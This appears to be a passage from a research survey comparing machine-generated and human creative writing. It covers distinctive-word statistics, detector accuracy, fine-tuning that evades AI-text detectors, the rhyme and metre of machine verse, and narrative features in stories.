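Delta reduces the difference between two texts to one number, which doesn't show which words produced it. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared methods for finding the words that distinguish two collections of texts, using speeches on abortion by Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate of use for each word from the other's, *to* and *the* ranked highest, because very common words show large absolute differences by chance.

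Ratios had the opposite fault of giving too much weight to rare words. The odds of a Republican using a form of *baby* were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which makes sense given how the parties argued, but the ratio for *April* was even higher, at 7.4. A rare word can easily turn up several times more often on one side by chance, and a word that only one side uses has an infinite ratio.

Weighted log-odds corrects for this. Suppose a word occurs *y* times in a collection of *n* words. For collections A and B, the formula is:

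δ = log[(*y*A + α) ÷ (*n*A + α₀ − *y*A − α)] − log[(*y*B + α) ÷ (*n*B + α₀ − *y*B − α)]

*z* = δ ÷ √[1 ÷ (*y*A + α) + 1 ÷ (*y*B + α)]

The α comes from a Dirichlet prior, an assumption about word frequencies that the researcher makes before counting. It works like a small number of imaginary occurrences added to each word's real ones, which keeps the ratio finite when a count is zero. The total of these imaginary occurrences for all words is α₀. The divisor in the second line is the approximate standard deviation of δ, and it is large when either count is small.

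In two invented collections of 100,000 words each, *remarked* occurs 200 times in the machine collection and 100 times in the human one, while *chandelier* occurs five times in the machine collection and once in the human one. The raw ratio is 2 for *remarked* and 5 for *chandelier*. But with α set at 0.01, *z* is about 5.7 for *remarked* and only 1.5 for *chandelier*, so the difference in *chandelier* could easily be due to chance.

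The method works for any two collections, including human and machine poems, but Monroe and colleagues found that it still made some function words too prominent. Using a larger α for words that are common overall reduces this problem by pulling the two collections' rates for those words together. The formula also treats every occurrence as separate evidence, so a single long story about a chandelier could put "chandelier" at the top of the list.

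### Telling detective novels from rewrites by single words

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing*, asked which words distinguish machine-written fiction from human fiction. They cut six novels by Agatha Christie and six by Dorothy L. Sayers into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one at a temperature of 0.7. They then trained five kinds of classifier on 70% of the texts. The classifiers used 30,302 single words and punctuation marks, without regard to their order.

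The classifiers were right between 93.1% and 98.1% of the time on texts they had not seen. The best was a simple linear one, which gives each word a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights. People did far worse when asked to pick out the machine's version from a pair of excerpts. The 119 volunteers each saw five pairs, with 90 seconds per pair, and got 297 of 595 answers right (49.9%). Few of them were native English speakers, and five pairs are a small sample of 8,068, so the result is little evidence of how a crime editor with more time would do.

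To see what the classifier relied on, Suvanto and colleagues examined 190 words that were fairly frequent and occurred at least three times as often in one set as in the other. These thresholds are high enough to exclude most differences due to chance. A word that barely met both, with about 75 uses in one set and 25 in the other, would have a weighted log-odds score of about 4.8.

Most of the 190 words were signs of rewording. Where Christie and Sayers wrote *said*, GPT-4.1 wrote *remarked*, *responded* or *mentioned*, and it used 14 of the 17 dialogue verbs on the list more often than they did. *Cried* became *exclaimed*, *beautiful* became *exquisite* and *body* became *corpse*. A few words reflected differences of period or place, such as *today* for *to-day* and American *realize* for *realise*. The model also tended to remove French phrases and clipped forms like *'em*.

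The word *exited* never occurs in the original excerpts used for training but occurs 61 times in the rewrites. Its log-odds score depends heavily on α. The score is about 3.4 with α at 0.5 but only about 0.9 with α at 0.01, because the zero count then makes the estimated standard deviation very large. A list of distinctive words is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states α.

Suvanto and colleagues also found that the rewrites had a more varied vocabulary. They measured entropy, which is higher when a text spreads its words more evenly over a larger vocabulary, and got 9.16 bits per word for the rewrites and 8.88 for the originals. They equate this with about 22% more variety in word choice. This is compatible with O'Sullivan's tight clusters, because a model can use many different words but in much the same way from one text to the next.

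The prompt could account for much of this. It told GPT-4.1 to keep the key details but make the new excerpt "structurally different to the original". Rewording "gave her notice" naturally produces "resigned", which GPT-4.1 wrote, and avoiding repeated uses of *said* from the original requires other verbs. Suvanto and colleagues acknowledge that asking for rewording may have invited synonyms. They describe the rewrites as preserving style, but the prompt does not mention style, the 1920s or Britain. It specifies only an author of crime novels, so *today* and *realize* are reasonable choices. Their preliminary experiments with outlines and continuations suggest that the text stays easy to detect without the rewording instruction, but the researchers don't yet report whether the same words would distinguish it from human writing.

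### What classifier accuracy measures

The 98% accuracy measures how rarely a classifier confuses the two sets of texts, not how different their styles are, and one trivial habit can be enough to tell them apart. If a model put a long dash in 98% of its stories and people did so in 2% of theirs, a classifier that looked only for the dash would be right 98% of the time. Suvanto and colleagues guarded against this by standardising dashes and quotation marks, and accuracy hardly changed in a trial with all punctuation and capitals removed.

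Many tiny differences can also add up to high classifier accuracy. Suppose people and a model differ by *d* standard deviations on each of *k* independent features, and each feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The best possible accuracy is then Φ(*d*√*k* ÷ 2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If *d* is 0.2, the two curves overlap by 92%, and a classifier with one such feature would be right only 54% of the time. With 100 features it would reach 84%, and with 400 about 98%. A single difference of 1.38 standard deviations, the size of GPT-4o's excess of participial clauses, gives only about 75%, even though a reader might well notice it and miss all 400 small ones.

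The detective excerpts seem closer to the case of many small differences. When Suvanto and colleagues removed 100 frequent, heavily weighted words from the classifier one at a time, its accuracy fell only from 98% to about 88%. The differences were spread over many words, which may be why readers did not notice them.

Accuracy also depends on the length of the text. Suvanto and colleagues report that Ghostbuster, an earlier detector, had an F1 score of 98.4% on stories from a Reddit writing forum but about 85% on creative samples of around 100 tokens. Shortening a text gives the classifier less evidence without making the style more human.

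A human-human baseline would help here too, because classifiers are also very good at telling human authors apart. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* cites a 2009 survey that described attribution among a fixed set of authors as broadly solved when there is plenty of text by each. For a direct comparison, a researcher could remove the characters' names from the detective data and train the same classifier to tell Christie from Sayers. If it reached 95%, then 98% for GPT-4.1 would look like an ordinary difference between two authors. If it reached only 70%, the machine's style would look much more unusual.

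Monroe and colleagues object to classification for a more basic reason. A classifier predicts the group from the words, but in the Senate speeches they studied, the party was already known, and party influenced word choice. The same applies when a researcher has generated the machine texts and knows which they are. It is then more useful to measure how much the words change with the writer, and a list of differences with their sizes shows this better than an accuracy score does.

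High accuracy also doesn't mean that the differences matter to the genre. The spelling *to-day* helps classifiers separate Christie from GPT-4.1, but it doesn't affect whether a story is a murder mystery. A 100-word excerpt is too short to show the conventions that readers of detective fiction care about, such as fair clues and a surprising culprit. Russell and colleagues come closer to measuring genre in *StoryScope* by training classifiers on coded narrative choices, though their accuracy scores have the same limits as a measure of how large the differences are.

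### Training a model on one author's books

Suvanto and colleagues argue that machine fiction would be hard to disguise because a forger would have to replace so many words. That is true of editing a finished text, but further training can change all of a model's word choices at once. In the experiment mentioned earlier from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), such training let most machine-written fiction escape detection.

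In one study, 28 writers from American graduate programmes were asked to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same task and prompt, which contained 20 passages by the author being imitated, a description of their style and a detailed summary of what should happen in the excerpt.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (continued its training on new examples) for 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the descriptions back into the passages. The training data for each copy excluded the excerpt it would later imitate.

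The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, while GPTZero flagged 91% and none. There were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, so 3% is a single text and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, but the drop is still far too large to be chance. Temperature does not explain the drop, because the researchers used 1.0 throughout. Copying is also an unlikely explanation, since they checked the texts for verbatim overlap with the books and regenerated any that reproduced the original excerpt.

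Fine-tuning also restored some of the vocabulary that GPT-4.1 tended to remove from the detective novels. When Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated Junot Díaz from a prompt, expert readers found its prose oddly poetic and full of clichés. The fine-tuned model used Spanish slang, as Díaz does. The model trained on Tony Tulathimutte's two books wrote ribald and somewhat profane prose, whereas GPT-4o wrote politely when prompted.

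In a companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), expert readers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted text, but the machine's in 62% of comparisons with fine-tuned text. In the 2025 study, the higher a prompted excerpt's Pangram score, the less often the experts chose it, so they were probably responding to some of the same features as the detector. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that link, and three measured features together accounted for 25.4%, leaving the rest unexplained.

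These results suggest that the marks belong largely to the model as its developer released it, rather than to everything the underlying network can write. This fits the finding that Llama 3's base versions use grammar at nearly human rates. But users can't simply prompt the marks away, since nearly all the texts remained detectable even with 20 sample passages in the prompt. Pascu and Trăușan-Matu (2025), in *Analysis of persona assigned LLMs*, found a similar limit when they asked GPT-4 to imitate the "Sirens" chapter of Joyce's *Ulysses*. GPT-4 came close on the frequency of letters and three-word sequences, but it invented no words, whereas Joyce invents them constantly.

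The prompted and fine-tuned texts differ in more than training. The prompted texts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30. Chakrabarty and colleagues also had the ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned texts. If anything, this editing should have restored some of that model's usual style, which makes the low detection rate more striking.

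Low detection doesn't prove that the styles match, any more than high accuracy proves that they are far apart. A detector looks for patterns found in the machine texts its developers collected, and a fine-tuned model's writing may have new patterns that those texts lack. Researchers could check for these by training a new classifier to separate the model's writing from new pages by the author it imitates. That would take many texts per author. The experiment produced only one for each, so it also cannot show whether a hundred stories from the Díaz model would cluster as tightly as GPT-4's did.

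## Sonnets and other verse forms

Verse forms have explicit rules about length, rhyme and metre, so they allow the most direct tests of whether a text follows its form. A program can check whether a sonnet has fourteen lines more easily than whether a detective story gives its readers fair clues. A Shakespearean sonnet rhymes ABAB CDCD EFEF GG, where lines with the same letter rhyme. It is written in iambic pentameter, so each line has five pairs of syllables, with the stress on the second syllable of each pair.

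### Measuring lines, rhyme and metre

A program can measure lines and stanzas just by counting line breaks. Most errors come from text that isn't part of the poem, such as dedications and epigraphs. Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, removed such text by hand from human poems in fixed-length forms.

For rhyme in English, researchers often use the Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) Pronouncing Dictionary, which lists the speech sounds and stressed syllables of more than 134,000 words. In *Shall I Compare Thee to a Machine-Written Sonnet?*, Benhardt, Hase and colleagues (2018) used these sounds and stresses to make a program's sonnets rhyme and scan. A program that checks finished poems looks up the last word of each line and counts two words as a rhyme if their sounds match from the last stressed vowel onwards. To check metre, it compares the dictionary's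 stresses with the pattern the form requires.

Here is the opening of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, with 1 for a stressed syllable and 0 for an unstressed one. One-syllable words have a question mark because their stress depends on the words around them.

| Line | Stresses | Final sound | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shall I compare thee to a summer's day? | ? ? 0 1 ? ? ? 1 0 ? | *-ay* | A |
| Thou art more lovely and more temperate: | ? ? ? 1 0 ? ? 1 0 0 | *-ut* | B |
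| Rough winds do shake the darling buds of May, | ? ? ? ? ? 1 0 ? ? ? | *-ay* | A |
| And summer's lease hath all too short a date: | ? 1 0 ? ? ? ? ? ? ? | *-ate* | C |

The pattern of iambic pentameter is 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1, and 12 of the 13 known stresses fit it. The exception is the last syllable of *temperate*, which a reader who hears the metre will stress lightly. But the stress is known for only about a third of the 40 syllables. The dictionary's marks for one-syllable words would not help much, because it marks nearly all of them as stressed, and "Rough winds do shake" would have four stresses in a row.

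The rhyme check fails too. Shakespeare's scheme is ABAB, but the program finds ABAC because modern speakers don't pronounce *temperate* to rhyme with *date*. It would also miss half-rhymes, such as *home* and *stone*. Accent also causes errors. Lau, Cohn and colleagues (2018) note in *Deep-speare* that *queen* and *been* rhyme for many British speakers but not in the dictionary. The same word can even change stress within a line. Walsh and colleagues quote Tennyson's "I cannot rest from travel: I will drink", where the first *I* is unstressed and the second is stressed.

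These errors matter less when a researcher classifies whole poems. In *Cultural Collapse* (2025), Heuser accepts only exact rhymes but classifies a poem as rhymed if at least 40% of its lines rhyme, so the quatrain above would still count as rhymed. Heuser tested this rule on poems that people had labelled as rhymed or unrhymed. It found 90% of the rhymed poems, and 88% of the poems it classified as rhymed were labelled that way.

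Metre can also be identified by scanning poems by hand, but this is slow. Walsh and colleagues did this for 426 poems, about 5% of their machine poems and 4% of their human ones. For Arabic, *Shaer* (2026) uses a classifier trained to recognise metres. It labels each verse separately, then assigns the poem a metre by majority vote.

Language models can be unreliable judges of metre. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), model judges failed to penalise significant faults of metre and sound that two scholars found in machine poems. Glaser, in *TrochAIc* (2025), asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to scan Shakespeare's Sonnet 129 and compared its answers with a computer scansion corrected by hand. The two scansions agreed on the underlying metre of only six of the fourteen lines. Claude marked four regular iambic lines as beginning with a stressed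 beat.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 24 forms

Walsh and colleagues studied the poems ChatGPT writes in response to simple requests. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for poems in 23 forms or styles, from sonnets and haiku to elegies and prose poems, plus a plain request for "a poem" as a 24th. They combined each with about 40 subjects and three prompt templates. The first template named the subject and form, the second also told the model not to use those words in the poem, and the third asked for a poem about something specific. This produced 2,880 poems per model, or 5,760 in all.

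The human comparison set contains 3,692 poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets, which label many poems by form. Some poems have two labels, so the human percentages below are calculated from 3,874 pairs of poem and form.

| Measure | Human | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems with at least one quatrain (four-line stanza) | 18.4% | 70.4% | 63.3% |
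| Quatrains as a share of all stanzas | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |
| Poems with at least one end rhyme | 65.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29.5% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
| Mainly iambic poems (hand-scanned sample) | just under 40% | almost 74% | about 53% |

Walsh and colleagues conclude that the models default to rhymed iambic quatrains. They think GPT-4's iambic figure is lower because the model is better at avoiding the metre in forms that don't call for it, such as haiku and free verse. When prompted only for "a poem", both models wrote a median of 36 lines.

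The default sometimes replaced the requested form. A limerick has five lines rhyming AABBA, usually with two unstressed syllables before each stress. Asked for a limerick on social commentary, GPT-4 wrote five quite funny quatrains in mostly iambic lines rhyming AABB. A more common fault was writing several correct limericks in a row, which is why the median response to a limerick request had 25 lines.

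The models also used *we*, *us* and *our* more than the human poets did, and *I* and *me* less. Walsh and colleagues suggest this may come from inclusiveness built into the models and from the models' lack of personal experience, but did not test either explanation.

*Heart*, *embrace*, *echo* and *whisper* were among the models' most distinctive words, as measured by the weighted log-odds method that Monroe and colleagues applied to Senate speeches. *Echo* or *whisper* appeared in 75% of GPT-4's poems, and at least one of *embrace*, *grace*, *dance* and *dreams* appeared in 87% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 also often opened with *upon*, *beneath*, *behold* or *within*. Each has an unstressed syllable followed by a stressed one, so it fits the start of an iambic line.

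The percentages in the table partly reflect an uneven mix of forms. Free verse and prose poems, which seldom have regular rhyme, make up 22% of the human collection but 8% of each model's poems. This widens the gap in rhyme but can't explain all of it, because the models' aubades (poems about dawn) and pastorals always contained at least one rhyme, though neither form requires any.

Glaser objects to the categories themselves, because elegies and aubades are defined by subject matter rather than form, and ballads belong to a varied tradition with no single pattern. Glaser would rather study how a poet handles stress within the line.

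### Stricter than the poets

GPT-3.5's sonnets had a median of 14 lines, but a quarter of them had 32 or more. Apart from a few outliers, GPT-4's sonnets all had 14 lines. GPT-4 also kept closer to the usual 19 lines of a villanelle and 39 lines of a sestina than the human poets did.

Some of the poets broke the form on purpose. In "Euler's Equation", Bino A. Realuyo adds an extra line and calls it "a rebellion, the fifteenth line of a sonnet". When human poets do this, perfect line counts improve GPT-4's adherence to the form but reduce its resemblance to human poetry, as in the invented example of 100 sonnets. But most of the overlong human poems repeat a form several times. Swinburne's "The Complaint of Lisa", for example, is a double sestina, with twelve stanzas of twelve lines. A sequence of ten perfect sonnets on one web page would count as a single sonnet of 140 lines, so the human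 poets appear to follow the forms less strictly than they do.

GPT-3.5's longest sonnets were usually several sonnets run together. Walsh and colleagues interpret these as the model failing to stop after one sonnet, which is reasonable given the prompt, but a deliberate sequence of sonnets would have the same line count.

Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026), in *POEMetric*, removed this human variation before comparing poems by people and models. They gathered 1,309 human poems from the same two websites and kept only the 203 (16%) that an algorithm matched to a regular pattern of metre and rhyme. They then asked 30 models for poems with the same forms and themes. The algorithm gave the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a form accuracy of 0.50. That is well above the 16% of human poems that passed the filter, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each model had to match a particular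 pattern and the poets could match any. Still, the study can't show that people follow the rules better than models do, because it excluded the human poems that didn't match a regular pattern.

Glaser found the same strictness in GPT-4o's use of stress. In iambic pentameter the even-numbered syllables are the strong positions, but poets don't stress all of them. Glaser cites hand counts by the metrist Marina Tarlinskaja, who found that the second, fourth, sixth and eighth syllables were stressed 84% of the time in Pope, 72% in Frost and 71% in Shakespeare, compared with 48% in ten-syllable stretches of prose. GPT-4o's lines were far more regular than any of these poets'.

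Of more than 100,000 lines of eighteenth-century pentameter, 41% had three unstressed syllables in a row, like "thee to a" in Sonnet 18, compared with 5% of lines in GPT-4o's blank verse (unrhymed iambic pentameter). About 30% of eighteenth-century blank verse lines had two unstressed syllables between two stressed ones, usually at the start of the line. When Glaser asked GPT-4o for this kind of variation, GPT-4o used it less often.

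Glaser explains that English poets get light lines almost automatically, because English sentences need so many small words like *to*, *a* and *in*. If so, the dense, noun-heavy style that Reinhart and colleagues found in GPT-4o's prose may contribute to the heavy beat of its verse, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Further training made another model's rhythm less regular. Glaser trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 1,000 pairs of consecutive lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, with the first line of each pair as input and the second as the answer. A copy without this training, told only to write as Milton, tended to pause after the fourth syllable and ended every line with a stop. The trained copy varied its pauses and let sentences run over the line ends, while still writing ten-syllable lines.

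### Models that rhymed too little

Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation*. They trained 36 models on large sets of human quatrains in English or German, then generated 1,000 new quatrains with each. The models ranged from two older systems built for verse to general models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3, and none was given a chat prompt.

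Fewer than 15% of the human quatrains had no rhyme, and three schemes (ABAB, AABB and ABCB) made up about 60%. Most of the models produced too many unrhymed quatrains, and in one of the older systems the share was about 30% or more.

Chen and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*) over all the rhyme schemes, where *p* and *q* are a scheme's shares in the two sets. The divergence is zero when every scheme has the same share in both sets. General models trained on plain quatrains averaged 0.94 in English and 1.11 in German. When each training quatrain came with labels for its rhyme scheme and metre, the averages fell to 0.79 and 0.91.

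The models also repeated themselves across poems. Most individual quatrains had about as varied a vocabulary as human ones, but the samples as a whole were less varied. In English, the average number of words before the vocabulary became too repetitive was 183 for the human quatrains and 116 for the better version of Llama 3. Chen and colleagues also used embeddings to find each quatrain's closest match within its own set. The average similarity was 48% for human quatrains in English and 58% for Llama 3's. No model copied a whole quatrain from its training data.

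Walsh and colleagues found that models rhyme more than human poets, and Chen and colleagues found that they rhyme less, partly because the two studies used different human poems for comparison. A model that rhymed in 75% of its quatrains would rhyme less than the collection Chen and colleagues used, but more than one with plenty of modern free verse. The models also differed, since Walsh and colleagues studied chat assistants, while Chen and colleagues trained theirs only to reproduce verse.

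### Lay and expert judges of sonnets

Lau and colleagues built Deep-speare, one of the two older systems, in 2018 from small neural networks and trained it on 2,685 sonnets from Project Gutenberg. It left fewer than 5% of its quatrains unrhymed because it kept replacing the last word of a line until a component trained to recognise rhyme accepted it. Another component selected lines that fitted iambic pentameter.

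Lau and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of quatrains, one written by a human and one by their system, and asked which was human. The workers were right 53% of the time, close to chance. When the quatrains came from a plain language model without the rhyme or metre components, they were right 74% of the time. Removing only the metre component left accuracy at 53%, so the workers seem to have ignored metre and relied on rhyme.

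A professor of English then rated 120 quatrains from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

| Average rating | Human quatrains | Deep-speare |
|---|---|---|
| Metre | 3.87 | 4.10 |
| Rhyme | 4.10 | 4.43 |
| Readability | 4.80 | 2.70 |
| Emotion | 4.37 | 2.90 |

The machine followed the rules slightly better than the poets, as GPT-4 later did with line counts, but its verse made little sense. Benhardt and colleagues quote one of its lines, "be put on the doctors of his endless doom". The ratings come from one expert, who was also an author of the paper, but the gaps in readability and emotion are large.

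Benhardt and colleagues' program produced sonnets that met every rule of rhyme and metre, because it allowed nothing else. The sonnets won a 2018 contest for machine poetry, but most of the trained judges distinguished every machine sonnet from the human ones. Readers who attended to more than rhyme could therefore still tell machine sonnets from human ones, even though the crowd workers were close to guessing.

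Machine verse has become much easier to understand since then, but expert readers still preferred human poems in 2026. In a study by Li and colleagues, seven judges with backgrounds in poetry or English literature rated 58 poems. The human poems averaged 3.46 out of 5 for overall quality, while those by the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 2.40. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on form with both the experts and the model judge, which was also Gemini 2.5 Pro.

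### Newer models and other languages

Later chat models also tended to rhyme. Heuser collected 15,018 poems from nine models, including ChatGPT and versions of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama 3.1. When prompts didn't mention rhyme, such as "Write a poem", between 93% and 99% of each model's poems rhymed. When prompts called for unrhymed verse, 53% still rhymed on average, including 88% of Gemini Pro's poems, 50% of Claude's, 36% of ChatGPT's and 25% of Llama's.

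Some of the prompts behind that 53% said "does NOT rhyme", but others asked for blank verse or the style of Walt Whitman and relied on the model having learned that these don't rhyme. Every model except ChatGPT tended to rhyme when asked for blank verse.

Li and colleagues, who tested models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, also found that default patterns persisted. Some of the weaker models wrote ballads in ABAB even when the prompt specified ABCB. In *Quantitative Analysis of Rhyme and Metre in LLM-generated Translations of Poetry* (2026), Klumpp had models translate Shakespeare's 154 sonnets into German and found that they did worse than professional translators, especially in reproducing the rhyme scheme. The type of prompt made a significant difference.

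General models may struggle with the metre itself in languages with less training data. The Sanskrit *anushtubh* is a 32-syllable verse with rules about which syllables must be long or short. In *Chandomitra* (2025), GPT-4o met all the rules in 31% of its attempts. In another 22%, it had the right number of syllables but broke the metre. Phi-3, a much smaller model, reached 57% after training on the task, so model size alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

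The most recent models appear in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (Park, Yu and Kim, 2026), which compared 189 human poems with poems by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Modern Korean poetry mostly has no fixed metre to score poems against, so the study measured five other features: total length, how much the lines vary in length, how many different grammatical endings close the lines, how often a line ends in a connective, and how closely the spacing follows standard Korean.

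Variation in line length was measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. A poem with lines of 4, 12 and 8 characters scores 0.41, and one with lines of 8, 8 and 8 scores zero. The models' lines varied less in length than the poets', with fewer kinds of ending and more connectives. About 36% of line endings in poems by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were connectives, compared with 21% in the human poems.

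Newer models were not closer to the human poets. Park and colleagues tested a classifier on seven models, and GPT-5.2's poems were the furthest from the human poems on these features. Given one poem by GPT-5.2 and one by a human, the classifier would tell which was which about 96% of the time. It was trained on GPT-4o's poems but not GPT-5.2's, so the two models' poems must share some traits.

Park and colleagues then added instructions based on the five features, such as varying the line lengths and using fewer connectives. The instructions closed at least 72% of the gap between the two newest models and the human poets on every feature except spacing, where they closed only 13%. Five native speakers who had majored in Korean literature ranked the three poems in each of 40 sets by how naturally human they seemed, giving two points for first place and one for second. Out of a possible 80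 points, GPT-5.2's ordinary poems averaged 26, its guided poems 45 and the human poems 49. The evaluators often disagreed with one another, and with only 40 sets, the small gap between the guided and human poems could be due to chance. But the guided poems clearly improved on the ordinary ones, so instructions can change much of the model's default evenness.

### Holiday verse and published poets

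Walsh and colleagues took their subjects from the Poetry Foundation's website, and 30 of the 39 in their printed list are occasions or holidays, such as weddings, Halloween and Father's Day. They didn't match the human poems to these subjects, and they acknowledge that both websites they used favour prestigious poets. Work by such poets is an odd comparison for a Father's Day limerick, which belongs with greeting-card verse that people also tend to write in rhyme and often on behalf of a family.

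When Walsh and colleagues left out the prompts about occasions and holidays, the models' use of *we* fell only slightly. They don't report the same test for rhyme or quatrains. In Heuser's results, models rhymed about 95% of the time when given the prompt "Write a poem", which mentions no occasion. Holiday prompts therefore can't be the main reason for the rhyming, though they may well have encouraged words like *heart* and *embrace*.

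The period of the human poems has a much larger effect. Heuser measured rhyme in 12,293 poems by poets born between 1600 and 2000. For about three centuries, the share of rhymed poems stayed between 84% and 91%. It fell to 70% in the late nineteenth century, 14% in the early twentieth and 4% among postwar poets. A model that rhymes 95% of the time is therefore 91 percentage points above postwar poets but only 4 to 11 points above poets from those first three centuries.

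Heuser concludes that the models rhyme more than poets of any period, but the smaller gap may come from the measurement. A program that counts only exact modern rhymes will miss pairs like *temperate* and *date*, mostly in old poems. Chat models tend to use plain pairs like *grace* and *embrace*, which the program will nearly always catch.

A continuation test controls for subject and period. Heuser gave models the first five lines of historical poems, asked them to complete each poem in the same style, and discarded completions that seemed memorized. The models rhymed less after modern openings than after old ones, but still much more than the postwar poets did. For postwar openings, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 rhymed about 60% of the time and the base version about 10%. Both versions received the same human lines, so the choice of poets can't explain this difference. Heuser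 also did not find that rhymed poems were notably over-represented among the poems in the models' training data.

Heuser attributes the difference to training that rewards a model for pleasing its users, who may like rhyme. This is plausible and would fit the 2018 finding that crowd workers judged sonnets by their rhymes, although base models also handle the instruction to complete a poem differently. The explanation also suggests that it would be fairer to compare models with recent amateur verse, such as greeting cards, song lyrics and poems on public forums. None of these studies makes that comparison, so their results show that chat models rhyme far more than modern literary poets, but not that they rhyme more than most people who write birthday poems.

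## Plot, character and theme in short stories and science fiction

To compare the content of stories, researchers first have to turn plot, character and theme into numbers or labels. Simple counting works for the lines of a sonnet, but it can't show how many subplots a short story has or whether it ends happily.

### Turning content into data

The simplest methods use vocabulary. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, such as *ship*, *captain* and *harbour*, and estimates how much of each story belongs to each group. Embeddings can serve the same purpose, since two stories about the sea will usually have similar embeddings. Researchers can apply these methods to thousands of stories without reading them, but the methods capture a story's subject better than the idea behind it.

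*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) gives an example of two stories that have few words in common but are both about how isolation on a journey affects people's relationships. In one, a crew travelling from Europe to the Americas quarrels over rations. In the other, astronauts on a long flight to Mars become friends because they have to share supplies. The study therefore uses a language model to describe each story's theme, events and outcome separately, so that two stories can match on theme but differ in outcome.

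A character network has a point for each character and a line between any two who appear together. It does not record the story's subject, so the engineer on Mars who writes to a sister on Earth would produce the same two points and one line as a couple on a farm.

Closed questions, which have a fixed set of possible answers, are closer to what a literary critic would ask. A researcher writes the questions, such as whether the narrator comments on the theme, and a person or a model answers them for every story. The answers are easy to count and understand, but they depend on who chose the questions and who answered them.

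### How StoryScope works

In *StoryScope*, Russell and colleagues used closed questions to compare 10,272 published stories with machine-generated stories based on the same premises. The human stories came from Books3, a collection of pirated ebooks. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes many as famous stories from popular anthologies, by writers such as Joyce Carol Oates and Stephen King.

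Gemini 2.5 read each story and wrote a premise of at most 120 words. The premise had to name a character or setting, include concrete details and convey the story's "essence / theme / style". It also gave an approximate length. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every premise.

To find good questions, Russell and colleagues took 100 premises and had a model summarise all six versions of each story in a fixed outline. The outline covered characters, relationships, events, plot, setting, the release of information, time order, point of view and style. GPT-5.1 compared the summaries and proposed 408 features that differed between the sources, and merging near-duplicates left 304. When the researchers compared full texts instead, the most useful features were mainly about style, and only six of the top 20 matched those from the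 summaries.

Gemini 3 Flash then read every story in full and answered the 304 questions. Each question called for a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, or a choice from a list. Gemini answered one group of questions at a time because it left almost a third unanswered in a trial with all of them at once.

Finally, the researchers trained a classifier called XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. They tested it on stories from 1,384 premises that were not used in training. With all 304 features, it separated human from machine stories with a macro-F1 of 96.0%. Without the 47 features that most depended on style, it reached 93.2%. With only the 39 features in the style group, it reached 85.8%.

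Identifying which of the six sources wrote a story was harder, and the macro-F1 was 68.4% without style features. Classifiers given the raw text scored over 99%, so plot is not the best evidence of who wrote a story, but readers can understand the differences it shows.

### The main contrasts

The table gives some of the largest or most discussed differences. The machine figures are averages over the five models.

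| Feature | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choice decides the ending | 46% | 69% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Story refers to other works by name | 47% | 24% |
| Emotion appears mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
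| Jumps in time, from 1 (fewest) to 5 | 2.40 | 2.12 |

The machine stories were more likely to state their themes explicitly. A story about grief, for example, typically ended with the narrator saying what the character had learned. The machine stories also had fewer subplots and fewer open endings. Their allusions to other books were usually vague, while human authors more often named a text or a writer.

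The difference in time order is much smaller. Human and machine-generated stories both score in the lower half of the scale, only 0.28 points apart, although Russell and colleagues write that human authors "subvert linearity". A classifier using only time features scored 62.0%, the lowest for any group of narrative features. Character features scored highest, at 80.2%.

People broke the fourth wall and addressed the reader directly more often than models did, but the paper's percentages for both also need correcting. It reports that people break the fourth wall in 67% of stories and models in 39%, and that people address the reader directly in 28% and models in 7%. These percentages seem to be a misreading of its table of features, which gives 0.67, 0.39, 0.28 and 0.07 as average scores on scales with several levels. The true shares could be lower.

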